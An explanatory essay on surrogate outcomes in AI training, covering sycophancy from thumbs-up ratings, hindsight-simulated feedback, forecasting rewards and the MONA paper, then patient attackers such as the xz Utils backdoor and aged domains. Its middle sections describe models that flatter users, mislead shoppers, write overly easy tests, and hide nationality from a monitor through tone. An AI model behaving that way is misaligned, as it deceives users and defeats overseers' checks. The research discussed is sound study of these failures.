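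Suppose older records show that people with a job after 18 months work 60% of the time over the next several years, and people without one work 30%. If a training course raises the share with a job at 18 months from 40% to 50%, the method predicts that long-term employment will rise from 42% to 45%. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a real training programme in California and were able to estimate its effect on employment over nine years from a year and a half of employment data.

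The method works only if the treatment affects the late outcome entirely through the early measurements. If the course in the example found people temporary jobs that ended in the 20th month, its true long-term effect could be zero, but the method would still predict a gain of three percentage points. The relationship between the early measurements and the late outcome in the older records must also hold for the people in the experiment.

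The step-by-step rewards in RUDDER and *TRACE* are surrogate outcomes too, and reinforcement learning can make them less reliable because training favors any action that raises the reward, including actions that improve the prediction without improving the result. This may partly explain why Tao and colleagues' agent did best with a moderate weight on the turn-level credits. Its score peaked at 35.6% and fell to 31.1% at the highest weight they tried, even though the final result still counted towards the reward.

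In medicine, a surrogate can fail to predict the outcome even when the treatment improves the surrogate in every patient. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Its main comparison included only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the irregular beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a matching placebo.

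Cancer drugs provide evidence about how often surrogates fail. American regulators often approve a drug because it shrinks tumours or delays their growth, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Kim and Prasad (2015), in *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival*, followed 36 such approvals made from 2008 to 2012. Later trials showed longer survival for five and failed to show it for 18, while the effect for the other 13 was still unknown. The surrogate therefore failed to predict a demonstrated survival benefit in 78% of the 23 cases with a known result. That may overstate the failures, because a trial can miss a real benefit if patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug.

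Some of these drugs receive accelerated approval, which gives patients early access to a drug but requires the company to run further trials. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. Regulators had converted 29 to regular approval, including at least nine that had shown neither benefit.

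## Judging a model's answers once their consequences are known

The quick ratings that developers use to train chatbots are surrogate outcomes too. They are foresight feedback, which depends on the rater's prediction of what will happen. Hindsight feedback comes from a rater who already knows what happened.

### What immediate ratings reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

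Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it had changed its mind, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

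A longer trial of the same kind might not have helped. If flattering models get better ratings than honest ones, a good rating is weak evidence of flattery, and another month of good ratings adds to that evidence.

Experiments suggest that flattering models get better ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot.

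People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people. Still, a developer with only the session ratings would have missed the difference and chosen the sycophantic chatbot. In a separate test, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three chatbots wanted to continue with that one.

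Similar behaviour occurs outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by scripting every message in a romance. Severe cases were rare, but users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Any thumbs-up they had given before then would have stayed in the data.

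### Asking people again after a few weeks

The obvious remedy is to ask people later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about hobbies. Across the eight advice groups, the model's instructions differed in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether they included personal information about the user.

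Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants answered follow-up questions. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also tended to make suggestions. People followed advice on serious matters nearly as readily as advice on trivial ones. Giving the model personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

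Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A developer who rewarded the immediate measurement would have taught the model to steer people from their problems towards their hobbies, and the later measurement gives no reason to do that. Immediate feedback can therefore undervalue a useful conversation as well as overvalue a flattering one, although this trial found no lasting benefit from the advice.

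The trial also shows how hindsight feedback can mislead. People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, but the gap was just as large in the hobby group, so it isn't good evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps acting on any suggestion makes people feel better, or motivated people are more likely both to act and to improve. If a developer rewarded every answer whose user later reported feeling better, some answers would be rewarded only because their users were motivated. A randomly chosen comparison group helps separate the effect of an answer from the motivation of its user, but ordinary chatbot use has no such group.

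Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they did, and studied only one conversation per person. They also filtered out harmful advice before anyone saw it, so the trial provides little evidence about vulnerable people who talk to an unfiltered chatbot for months.

### Simulating the outcome

Training a model on follow-ups like these would require thousands of people to wait weeks, and some would suffer the results of bad advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating the consequences instead, in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A second model then simulates what happens next, and the rater sees this before judging the assistant.

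The difference from ordinary RLHF is in whose beliefs determine the rating. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Each sum runs over the possible states of the world, s, and U(s) is the benefit the user can expect in that state. The user's belief after the conversation is b(s), and the simulator's is P(s). The assistant can change b by what it tells the user, but it can't change P this way if the simulator never sees the conversation.

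Suppose a customer wants a television with an 8K screen, and the one on offer has a 30% chance of having one. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant gives the true odds, buying has an expected value of −0.4, so the customer doesn't buy and gets 0. If the assistant convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, the customer buys expecting a value of 0.8, but the purchase is still worth −0.4 on average. Lying therefore scores higher than honesty under foresight feedback, which is based on what the customer expects, but lower under hindsight feedback, which is based on what the customer gets.

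The simulation also has to run long enough to reach the consequences that matter. Liang and colleagues proved that if raters see N steps beyond the conversation, the resulting error in comparing two assistants is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the maximum error is 9 with no hindsight, about 3 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still 60 after 50 steps. A simulation that ends when the customer opens the box may be long enough for a television but is far too short for a change of career.

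### The shopping task

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simulated shop. The customer chooses among three products and needs one with a certain feature, preferably at the lowest price. Only the assistant can see the full list of features, some of which are unspecified. The customer asks questions, then buys one or leaves.

A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so buying that product gives 1 and buying a suitable one at twice the price gives 0.5.

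Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and compared pairs of shops. Its preferences became the training data for smaller models. For RLHF, it chose the better shop right after the conversations, while for RLHS it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight because the customer learns nothing about the products it didn't buy.

Llama-2-7B, one of the smaller models, earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 when trained with immediate feedback, but its customers' average utility fell to −0.71. It had learned to tell customers what they wanted to hear. When one customer asked for the cheapest 8K television, it recommended a $1,010 set whose listing did not specify a resolution, although a $1,438 set definitely had 8K. When the model was trained with partial hindsight, its average rating was only 0.41, but utility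 rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with a different model, Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained by RLHF, and half used one trained by RLHS. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

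| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings. After raters learned one fact about the purchase, the RLHF assistant's rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS assistant's rating hardly changed.

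Almost no time passed between the two ratings, since the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. The improvement therefore came from information about the outcome. Participants who waited a month without learning whether their television had an 8K screen would have had no new reason to change their ratings. But nobody spent their own money or took a television home. Participants also learned the same kind of fact that the training had rewarded, so the study can't show whether a simulated outcome predicts how satisfied people would be after a year.

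Some evidence suggests that the honesty carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained the models only on shopping, but the RLHS version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up facts, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the RLHF version.

### What a simulator can miss

A rater can penalise only the consequences that the simulation includes. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three products had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. It had the racks, so a customer with partial hindsight would be satisfied and never learn about the wasted $180. Showing raters the facts about all three products, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, would reveal the assistant's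 error, but real advice rarely comes with a complete list of the alternatives.

The simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes do limited harm because they don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model in one test, average utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71.

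This argument is convincing for random mistakes but weaker for consistent ones. Suppose the simulator always predicts that cheap laptops will last five years, when many of them fail in two. The assistant can't change that prediction, but training will reward it for selling cheap laptops. More training makes the problem worse, as with other surrogate rewards.

The simulator may also omit consequences that nobody knew about when it was built. For example, a simulator that follows a user only to the end of a difficult conversation with a friend would miss a gradual loss of satisfaction with friends in general. Ibrahim and colleagues could measure that loss only by following real people for three weeks. To find such omissions, a developer could contact a small random sample of users after a few weeks and compare their answers with the simulator's predictions. The sample would be too small to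 train on but might be large enough to show where the simulator is wrong.

### Forecasts that time settles

Some of a model's answers can be checked against the actual outcome, so nobody has to simulate it or ask people how they feel about it. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass by Friday, anyone can look up on Saturday whether it passed. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used such questions to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

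To avoid waiting, they replayed the past. They took a collection of news articles, chose a cutoff date and hid everything published after it. Using only the earlier articles, they generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen in the following days or weeks. The model read the permitted articles and gave a probability, p. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, without seeing the forecast. The reward was then

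y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This formula rewards honesty about uncertainty. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns −0.61 on average, a forecast of 90% earns −0.76 and a forecast of 99% earns −1.39. A rater who prefers confident answers might rank the three forecasts in the opposite order.

The training questions used cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025. Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on later questions, including 293 from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Training improved the model's score on the Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. A related model seven times larger scored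 0.211 without this training.

The model's starting score was hardly better than it would have got by always answering 50%, so part of the gain may have come from learning not to be overconfident. The average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right fell from 0.22 to 0.10. All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published the trained model and its data, so others can check the result.

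### Leakage from the future

Replay is useful only if the model can't find out the answers. They could leak in through the articles, because publishers sometimes revise a story and keep its original date. Turtel and colleagues excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates but relied on publishers' dates for the rest. As with old web text, a crawler's own record of when it saved the page would be safer.

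The model could also have seen answers during its earlier training. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B in April 2025, after most of the events in the training questions. If its original training text had covered those events, the reward would have taught it to remember instead of forecast. Turtel and colleagues state that every training event was settled after the model's knowledge cutoff. The poor starting score also suggests that the model remembered little about the test questions, although training might have taught it to use what it did remember more effectively.

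Replayed questions can only cover outcomes between the model's cutoff and today, because using earlier outcomes would risk leakage. In December 2026, that period is only about five months for a model with a June 2026 cutoff. A question about the next five years couldn't be scored until those years had passed.

### Waiting a day for the reward

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, avoided replay by asking about events that hadn't happened yet. Each day their system collected about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and kept 500, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would fall in a certain range. At 8 p.m. an agent searched the web and gave a probability for each question, and the system stored everything the agent had done. At 8.30 p.m. the next day the system looked up the outcomes, filled in the rewards and updated the model.

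Leaked outcomes are very unlikely because the outcomes don't exist when the agent makes its forecasts. Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days and then tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. The forecasts generally became more accurate with each day of training, and the models' stated confidence also became more reliable.

What the models learned is less clear. The agents could read prediction markets, websites where people bet on events and the prices reflect the crowd's estimate of each event's probability. An agent could therefore improve by learning to find and copy the market price, which is useful but wouldn't help on a question that no market covers. Han and colleagues allowed access to the markets because similar systems do, and they have not yet measured how much it helped.

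The daily schedule also favours questions with quick answers. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no answer when the system checked, because the website was late or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system discarded these questions, which is better than recording them all as "no" and creating pending labels like those in fraud data, but discarding them can still teach the model the wrong probabilities.

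Suppose 400 of 1,000 events happen and 600 don't. If websites promptly report 80% of the events that happen but only 54% of those that don't, the system keeps 320 "yes" answers and 324 "no" answers. It discards the other 356 questions, about the same share as in *FutureWorld*. The model will then learn that such events happen about half the time rather than 40% of the time. Nobody has measured whether the missing answers in *FutureWorld* are unbalanced in this way.

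The system could keep unanswered questions and check them again later. Han and colleagues already wait two days in a separate daily test of finished models, so that more answers are available. Longer waits are harder during training, because a model updated daily will have changed 30 times before a month-long forecast can be scored. Replay handles month-long questions more easily, but Turtel and colleagues also discarded events that their second model couldn't settle with high confidence. Both methods therefore train mostly on events that finish soon and leave a clear public record. Neither study could test whether the skill carries over to questions that take years to settle, such as whether a new law will reduce crime.

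### The case against rewarding outcomes

An agent that runs programs or manages money affects the outcomes it is judged on, and may also be able to affect how people measure them, whereas a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Dallas doesn't change the temperature. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding such an agent for outcomes can be dangerous, because it may find a way to earn the reward that its overseers would reject if they understood it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

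Farquhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with hacks that take several steps, where each step looks harmless and only the combination pays off. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so the agent learns to set up the later ones. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes that credit. Instead of the discounted return, the agent at step i maximises only

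rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is the overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this approval before seeing what the step leads to. An agent that uses step 3 to prepare a trick for step 10 gains nothing at step 3 unless the overseer already considers the preparation a good idea. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the overseer. This method rules out step-by-step rewards calculated from later results, as in RUDDER, because they would give the preparation credit for the trick.

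### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how thorough they were, and the program's reward depended on how many tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers, all ten tests could use primes, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass. Rewards rose, but the programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, which used the same scoring, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

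Farquhar and colleagues had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, so that it had room to improve. They think this subtly affected what it learned, so the experiment is better evidence that the hack can occur than of how often it would.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The model had an incentive to cheat because nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

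With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's small loan and stable job favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model's rewrite emphasized how little the teacher had left after expenses. The monitor did not detect this, and the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as an honest method allows, and changing the nationality made no difference.

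The penalty for mentioning nationality probably didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed it and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used tone instead. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent needed to plan a few steps further ahead to do the task well, and in some settings it could do this without learning to block the camera.

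### Where the two methods disagree

RLHS and MONA seem to give opposite advice, since RLHS lets raters see the outcome and MONA forbids it. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when the approval in their loan experiment depends on a simulated outcome. They had a frozen model make the loan decision at the end of each task and used that decision to score the agent's rewrite. The agent soon learned to write in a tone that led the frozen model to favour the rewarded nationalities, so the hidden discrimination returned. The agent couldn't change the frozen model but could learn how to use it, which is another form of the weakness of a consistently mistaken simulator.

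But MONA doesn't solve the problem that RLHS addresses. A false claim that a television has an 8K screen is a single step, and it earns approval immediately if the overseer believes it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent this kind of flattery, and that an agent trained with it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of each step. They would rather give overseers better tools for checking single steps than show them outcomes. In the shop, this could mean giving the rater the list of features, which would expose the lie before anyone bought a television.

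Checking a model's answer against known facts works when somebody can look those facts up, but not for a forecast or advice on whether to change careers, because the right answer isn't known yet. An overseer who approves such answers by predicting their consequences can teach the model only what the overseer already believes, including any mistakes.

MONA also reduces performance when an agent's best ideas are ones its overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. In Go, giving up such moves would bring no safety benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and a move can't tamper with the score. In a business, an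 equally surprising action might be brilliant, or it might be fraud that doesn't appear in the accounts. Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in the systems of 2025, so they suggested MONA only for special cases in which even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody fully trusts the monitor.

The choice therefore depends largely on whether the agent can influence how the outcome is measured, and on how well an overseer can judge a step in advance.

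| Task | Can the agent influence the measurement? | Can an overseer judge a step in advance? | Better feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting the weather | No | Poorly | Real outcome |
| Recommending a television | Slightly, by hiding alternatives | Yes, with the list of features | Either |
| Advising on a career | Yes, by flattering the user | Poorly | Later follow-up, with a comparison group |
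| Writing a program and its own tests | Yes | Mostly | Approval of each step |
| Running a company's accounts for a year | Yes | Mostly, if steps are small | Approval of each step |

In the career example, neither kind of feedback is very good. Someone a chatbot has flattered for months may still think well of its advice a year later, so the follow-up should include facts such as income as well as the person's opinion.

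The size of a step matters for the last two tasks. If the accounting agent submits a whole month's work at once, it can hide a complicated scheme inside a single step, where MONA offers no protection. If it submits every entry separately, each is easy to check, but somebody has to check thousands of them.

Outcomes can still help a developer who uses approval by showing which overseers predict well. For example, the developer could compare an overseer's approvals in January with an audit in December. But an overseer who is paid according to the agent's measured results has a reason to approve whatever raises them. Farquhar and colleagues imagine using a prediction market as the overseer in the loan experiment. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, so the agent would receive approval for cheating. The December audit should therefore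 use records that the agent could not have altered, such as statements sent directly by the bank.

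## Attackers who wait, buy or inherit age

A patient attacker can pass many tests of age by behaving well at first, much as someone who plans to steal next year can keep honest books until the auditors relax. An audit of last year's accounts can't reveal that plan. Economists have studied this problem since before the web existed, often using spies and informants as examples.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. Only actions can show reliability, so even a hostile informant has a reason to give accurate information for a while, then exploit the resulting trust once a betrayal is worth enough. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find the same sequence in later research, where someone builds trust and then destroys it by exploiting it.

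### A traitor's two reports

A simplified version with two periods and invented numbers shows the reasoning. A ministry thinks there is an 80% chance that its informant is loyal and a 20% chance that he works for the enemy. In each period he makes a report and the ministry acts on it. The ministry gains the amount at stake from the enemy if the report is true and loses the same amount to the enemy if it is false. The ministry then finds out whether the report was true, and if he lied, it never trusts him again.

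Suppose the first stake is 1 and the second is x. If an enemy agent lies immediately, he gains 1 and nothing afterwards. If he tells the truth first, he loses 1 and then gains x by lying, for a total of x − 1. Waiting is therefore better for him if x is more than 2.

If x is 1.5, a disloyal informant lies at the first opportunity, so a true first report proves that the informant is loyal. If x is 5, loyal and disloyal informants both tell the truth at first, so a true report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance that the informant is loyal stays at 80%. The ministry has good reason to trust him again, because it will gain 3 on average, but one time in five it will lose 5.

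More periods don't necessarily help. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) give an example in which a board fills a post for each of five terms. One candidate is dependable and worth 0.5 a term to the board. The other is more capable and worth 1 a term if he follows the board's policy, but nothing if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its views. If he doesn't, he would still like to keep the job.

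Salonen and Wiberg found a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. A disloyal candidate follows the board's policy for three terms, has an even chance of abandoning it in the fourth, and always abandons it in the fifth if they haven't already. After three loyal terms, the board's estimate of the chance that the candidate is loyal is still one in three, because a disloyal candidate would have behaved identically. A loyal fourth term raises it to one in two.

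In both examples, a single betrayal exposes the traitor. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to informants whose information is sometimes wrong. Because honest informants then make some false reports too, a dishonest one can deceive people repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

### What waiting has to cost

Waiting becomes unattractive if it costs more than the betrayal yields. Suppose an attacker spends h a year to keep an identity until it is T years old, has a probability s of getting that far undiscovered, and can then gain V from an attack. Roughly, the attack is worthwhile if sV is greater than hT. An honest owner who gains B from using the identity will keep it if B is greater than hT. Age therefore separates the two only if

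sV < hT < B

Economists call this costly signalling. In Michael Spence's example, a degree can be evidence of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful, because able students find it easier to complete. Domain renewal fees are a weak signal of this kind. Palo Alto Networks said in 2019 that they were usually less than $10 a year, so ten years of fees would usually come to less than $100. That would deter someone who expects to make $20 from a domain, but not someone who plans to steal a company's secrets.

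A defender can also limit what an attacker gains by keeping the stakes small at first. Suppose trust grows in stages. The first stake is 1, and each later stake is g times the one before. Behaving well for a stage costs the attacker a share k of that stage's stake, while a betrayal gains the whole stake and ends the relationship. An attacker who behaves well for n stages and then betrays the defender gains

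gⁿ − k(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

If g is 1 + k, this equals 1 no matter how long the attacker waits. If stakes grow more slowly than that, the attacker does best to strike at the first opportunity, when the stakes are smallest. If they grow faster, the attacker does better the longer they wait.

| Cost of good behaviour (share of the stake) | Fastest safe growth per stage | Stages until the stake is 100 times larger |
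| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 7 |
| 10% | 10% | 49 |
| 1% | 1% | 463 |
| Nothing | None | Never |

For the informant the cost was 100%, so the second stake could safely be at most twice the first. Leaving a domain unused costs its owner almost nothing, so a long period of disuse doesn't justify trusting it with more. The rule assumes that the defender notices a betrayal before the next stage and that the attacker doesn't mind waiting. If the attacker needs money soon, stakes can safely grow faster.

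### When the defender gains from the wait

A long deception can benefit the person deceived. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, the board can expect a total of about 4.2 over the five terms from the capable candidate, compared with 2.5 from the dependable one. Even if the capable candidate is disloyal, the board can expect about 3.9, because he does three or four terms of good work while he hides his intentions. This depends on a disloyal term earning the board nothing rather than ruining it.

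Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied how stakes should change over time in a similar relationship. For example, a manufacturer recommends prices to a retailer whose motives it doesn't know. The retailer can follow the advice or exploit it, and the manufacturer stops giving useful advice once the retailer exploits it. If their interests may conflict sharply, starting with small stakes and increasing them is best for both. If the possible conflict is mild, starting with large stakes and reducing them is best for the manufacturer but not for the retailer.

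In one example with ten periods, the chance that the decision-maker is unbiased starts at 10% and reaches 50% after nine periods of good behaviour. By Atakan and colleagues' formula, about 75% of the total stakes are in the last period, when the decision-maker is still as likely to be biased as not. Their aim is to keep a doubtful partner useful for as long as possible, rather than to expose one early. A defender who could not survive a betrayal in the last period should let stakes grow more slowly or cap them.

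Giving great weight to a person's record can also distort honest behaviour. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an investor whose financial adviser may be trying to get rid of surplus stock. Recommending the stock makes any adviser look more like the dishonest kind, even if the recommendation turns out to be right. An honest adviser who wants people to listen in future may therefore advise against a good investment. If the adviser cares enough about future influence, the advice conveys no useful information.

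### The maintainer who waited

The best-documented patient attack on open-source software was on xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. One unpaid engineer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In 2021, somebody with the username JiaT75, later known as Jia Tan, made their first known contribution to an open-source project, replacing a safe printing function in another library with a less secure one. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes an account that calls the change suspicious in retrospect, but nobody noticed it at the time. It could have passed for an honest mistake, the kind of cover that Benabou and Laroque describe.

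In 2022 Tan sent a patch to xz's mailing list. Almost immediately, a newcomer, Jigar Kumar, complained that Collin was updating the software too slowly. Dennis Ens and several others who had never posted there joined in. Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, describes Tan, Ens and Kumar as three identities that pressured Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that his resources were too limited and that Tan might have a bigger role in future, according to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*.

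Tan became co-maintainer and, in July 2023, asked OSS-Fuzz, a public service that tests software for flaws, to disable a feature that the backdoor would later rely on. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained the backdoor. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) explains that on affected systems the backdoor looked for hidden commands at the start of an SSH session, the usual way to log in to a server remotely. The attacker could then run any command without logging in.

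Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become slow, and disclosed it on 29 March 2024. Version 5.6.0 had been out for 34 days by then, so a cooldown of seven or even 30 days would have ended before the disclosure.

CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in a catalogue of software attacks, attributes the compromise to a malicious maintainer, so checking that releases came from the right account would not have helped. The attacker had to do more than two years of real maintenance work, but that effort was probably small compared with the value of secret access to a large number of servers.

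Nobody knows how many other maintainers are waiting in this way, because those who hide their intentions well look honest. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that two open-source organisations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned soon afterwards of similar takeover attempts on JavaScript projects. A maintainer can also turn harmful without having planned to. Tanaka and colleagues mention packages such as node-ipc, whose legitimate maintainers released destructive updates to protest against world events.

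### Domains left to age

Letting a domain age is much easier, because the owner doesn't have to do anything useful with it. The hackers who attacked customers of the software company SolarWinds controlled their malware through a domain they had registered in 2018 and barely used for two years. After the main attack began in March 2020, lookups of the domain rose about 165-fold.

*Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2021) describes a system that Palo Alto Networks built to find domains that attackers register long before using them. The system flags domains that have had little traffic and suddenly join the busiest 5%. In September 2021 it found about 26,000 a day, of which 3.8% were malicious. The company's earlier figure for newly registered domains was 1.27%, so the flagged domains appear to be about three times as likely to be malicious as new ones.

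The two figures are hard to compare directly. The older one counted only domains that the company's own filter linked to malware or phishing. Liu and colleagues also counted any domain flagged by even one scanner on VirusTotal, which would raise the share. Their figure also covers domains whose traffic suddenly jumped, rather than old domains in general. One of their examples was only two months old at the time of its jump, so the jump may be better evidence than the domain's age.

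Even a burst of traffic can have an innocent explanation. Liu and colleagues describe two domains used by the Pegasus spyware. The domains were registered in 2019 and had about 15 lookups a day until 18 July 2021, when traffic rose 56-fold. That day, Amnesty International published a forensic report naming both domains, so many of the lookups may have come from curious readers and security researchers.

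As a rough estimate, 3.8% of 26,000 is about 1,000 malicious domains a day. Palo Alto Networks counted about 200,000 new domains a day in 2019, which implies about 2,500 malicious ones. Waiting to use a domain is therefore probably less common than using it immediately, but far from rare. Many attackers don't wait long. Unit 42, the company's research team, found that potentially malicious domains first seen in spring 2022 had begun to carry traffic an average of 5.57 days after registration.

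### Borrowers who don't exist

Lenders face patient attackers who use synthetic identities. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine social security number and a made-up name, into a person who doesn't exist. The fraudster borrows small amounts in that name and repays them on time. Once lenders raise the credit limits, the fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears.

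In February 2013 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a scheme that allegedly used more than 7,000 false identities and caused at least $200 million in losses. That is up to about $29,000 per identity, far more than the interest lenders would have earned on a few small loans repaid before the default.

The prevalence of this fraud is hard to measure because an invented person won't complain, whereas someone whose card is stolen eventually will. The lender may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt, in which case it is never labeled as fraud.

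### Buying age

An attacker who doesn't want to wait can buy an account that someone else has already aged. Kurt Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, followed 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts for ten months. During the months they were active, these sellers seem to have registered 10–20% of all accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. They earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from several million accounts, so a typical account cost well under a dollar. The study covered the market as a whole, so these figures don't show how many buyers wanted old accounts.

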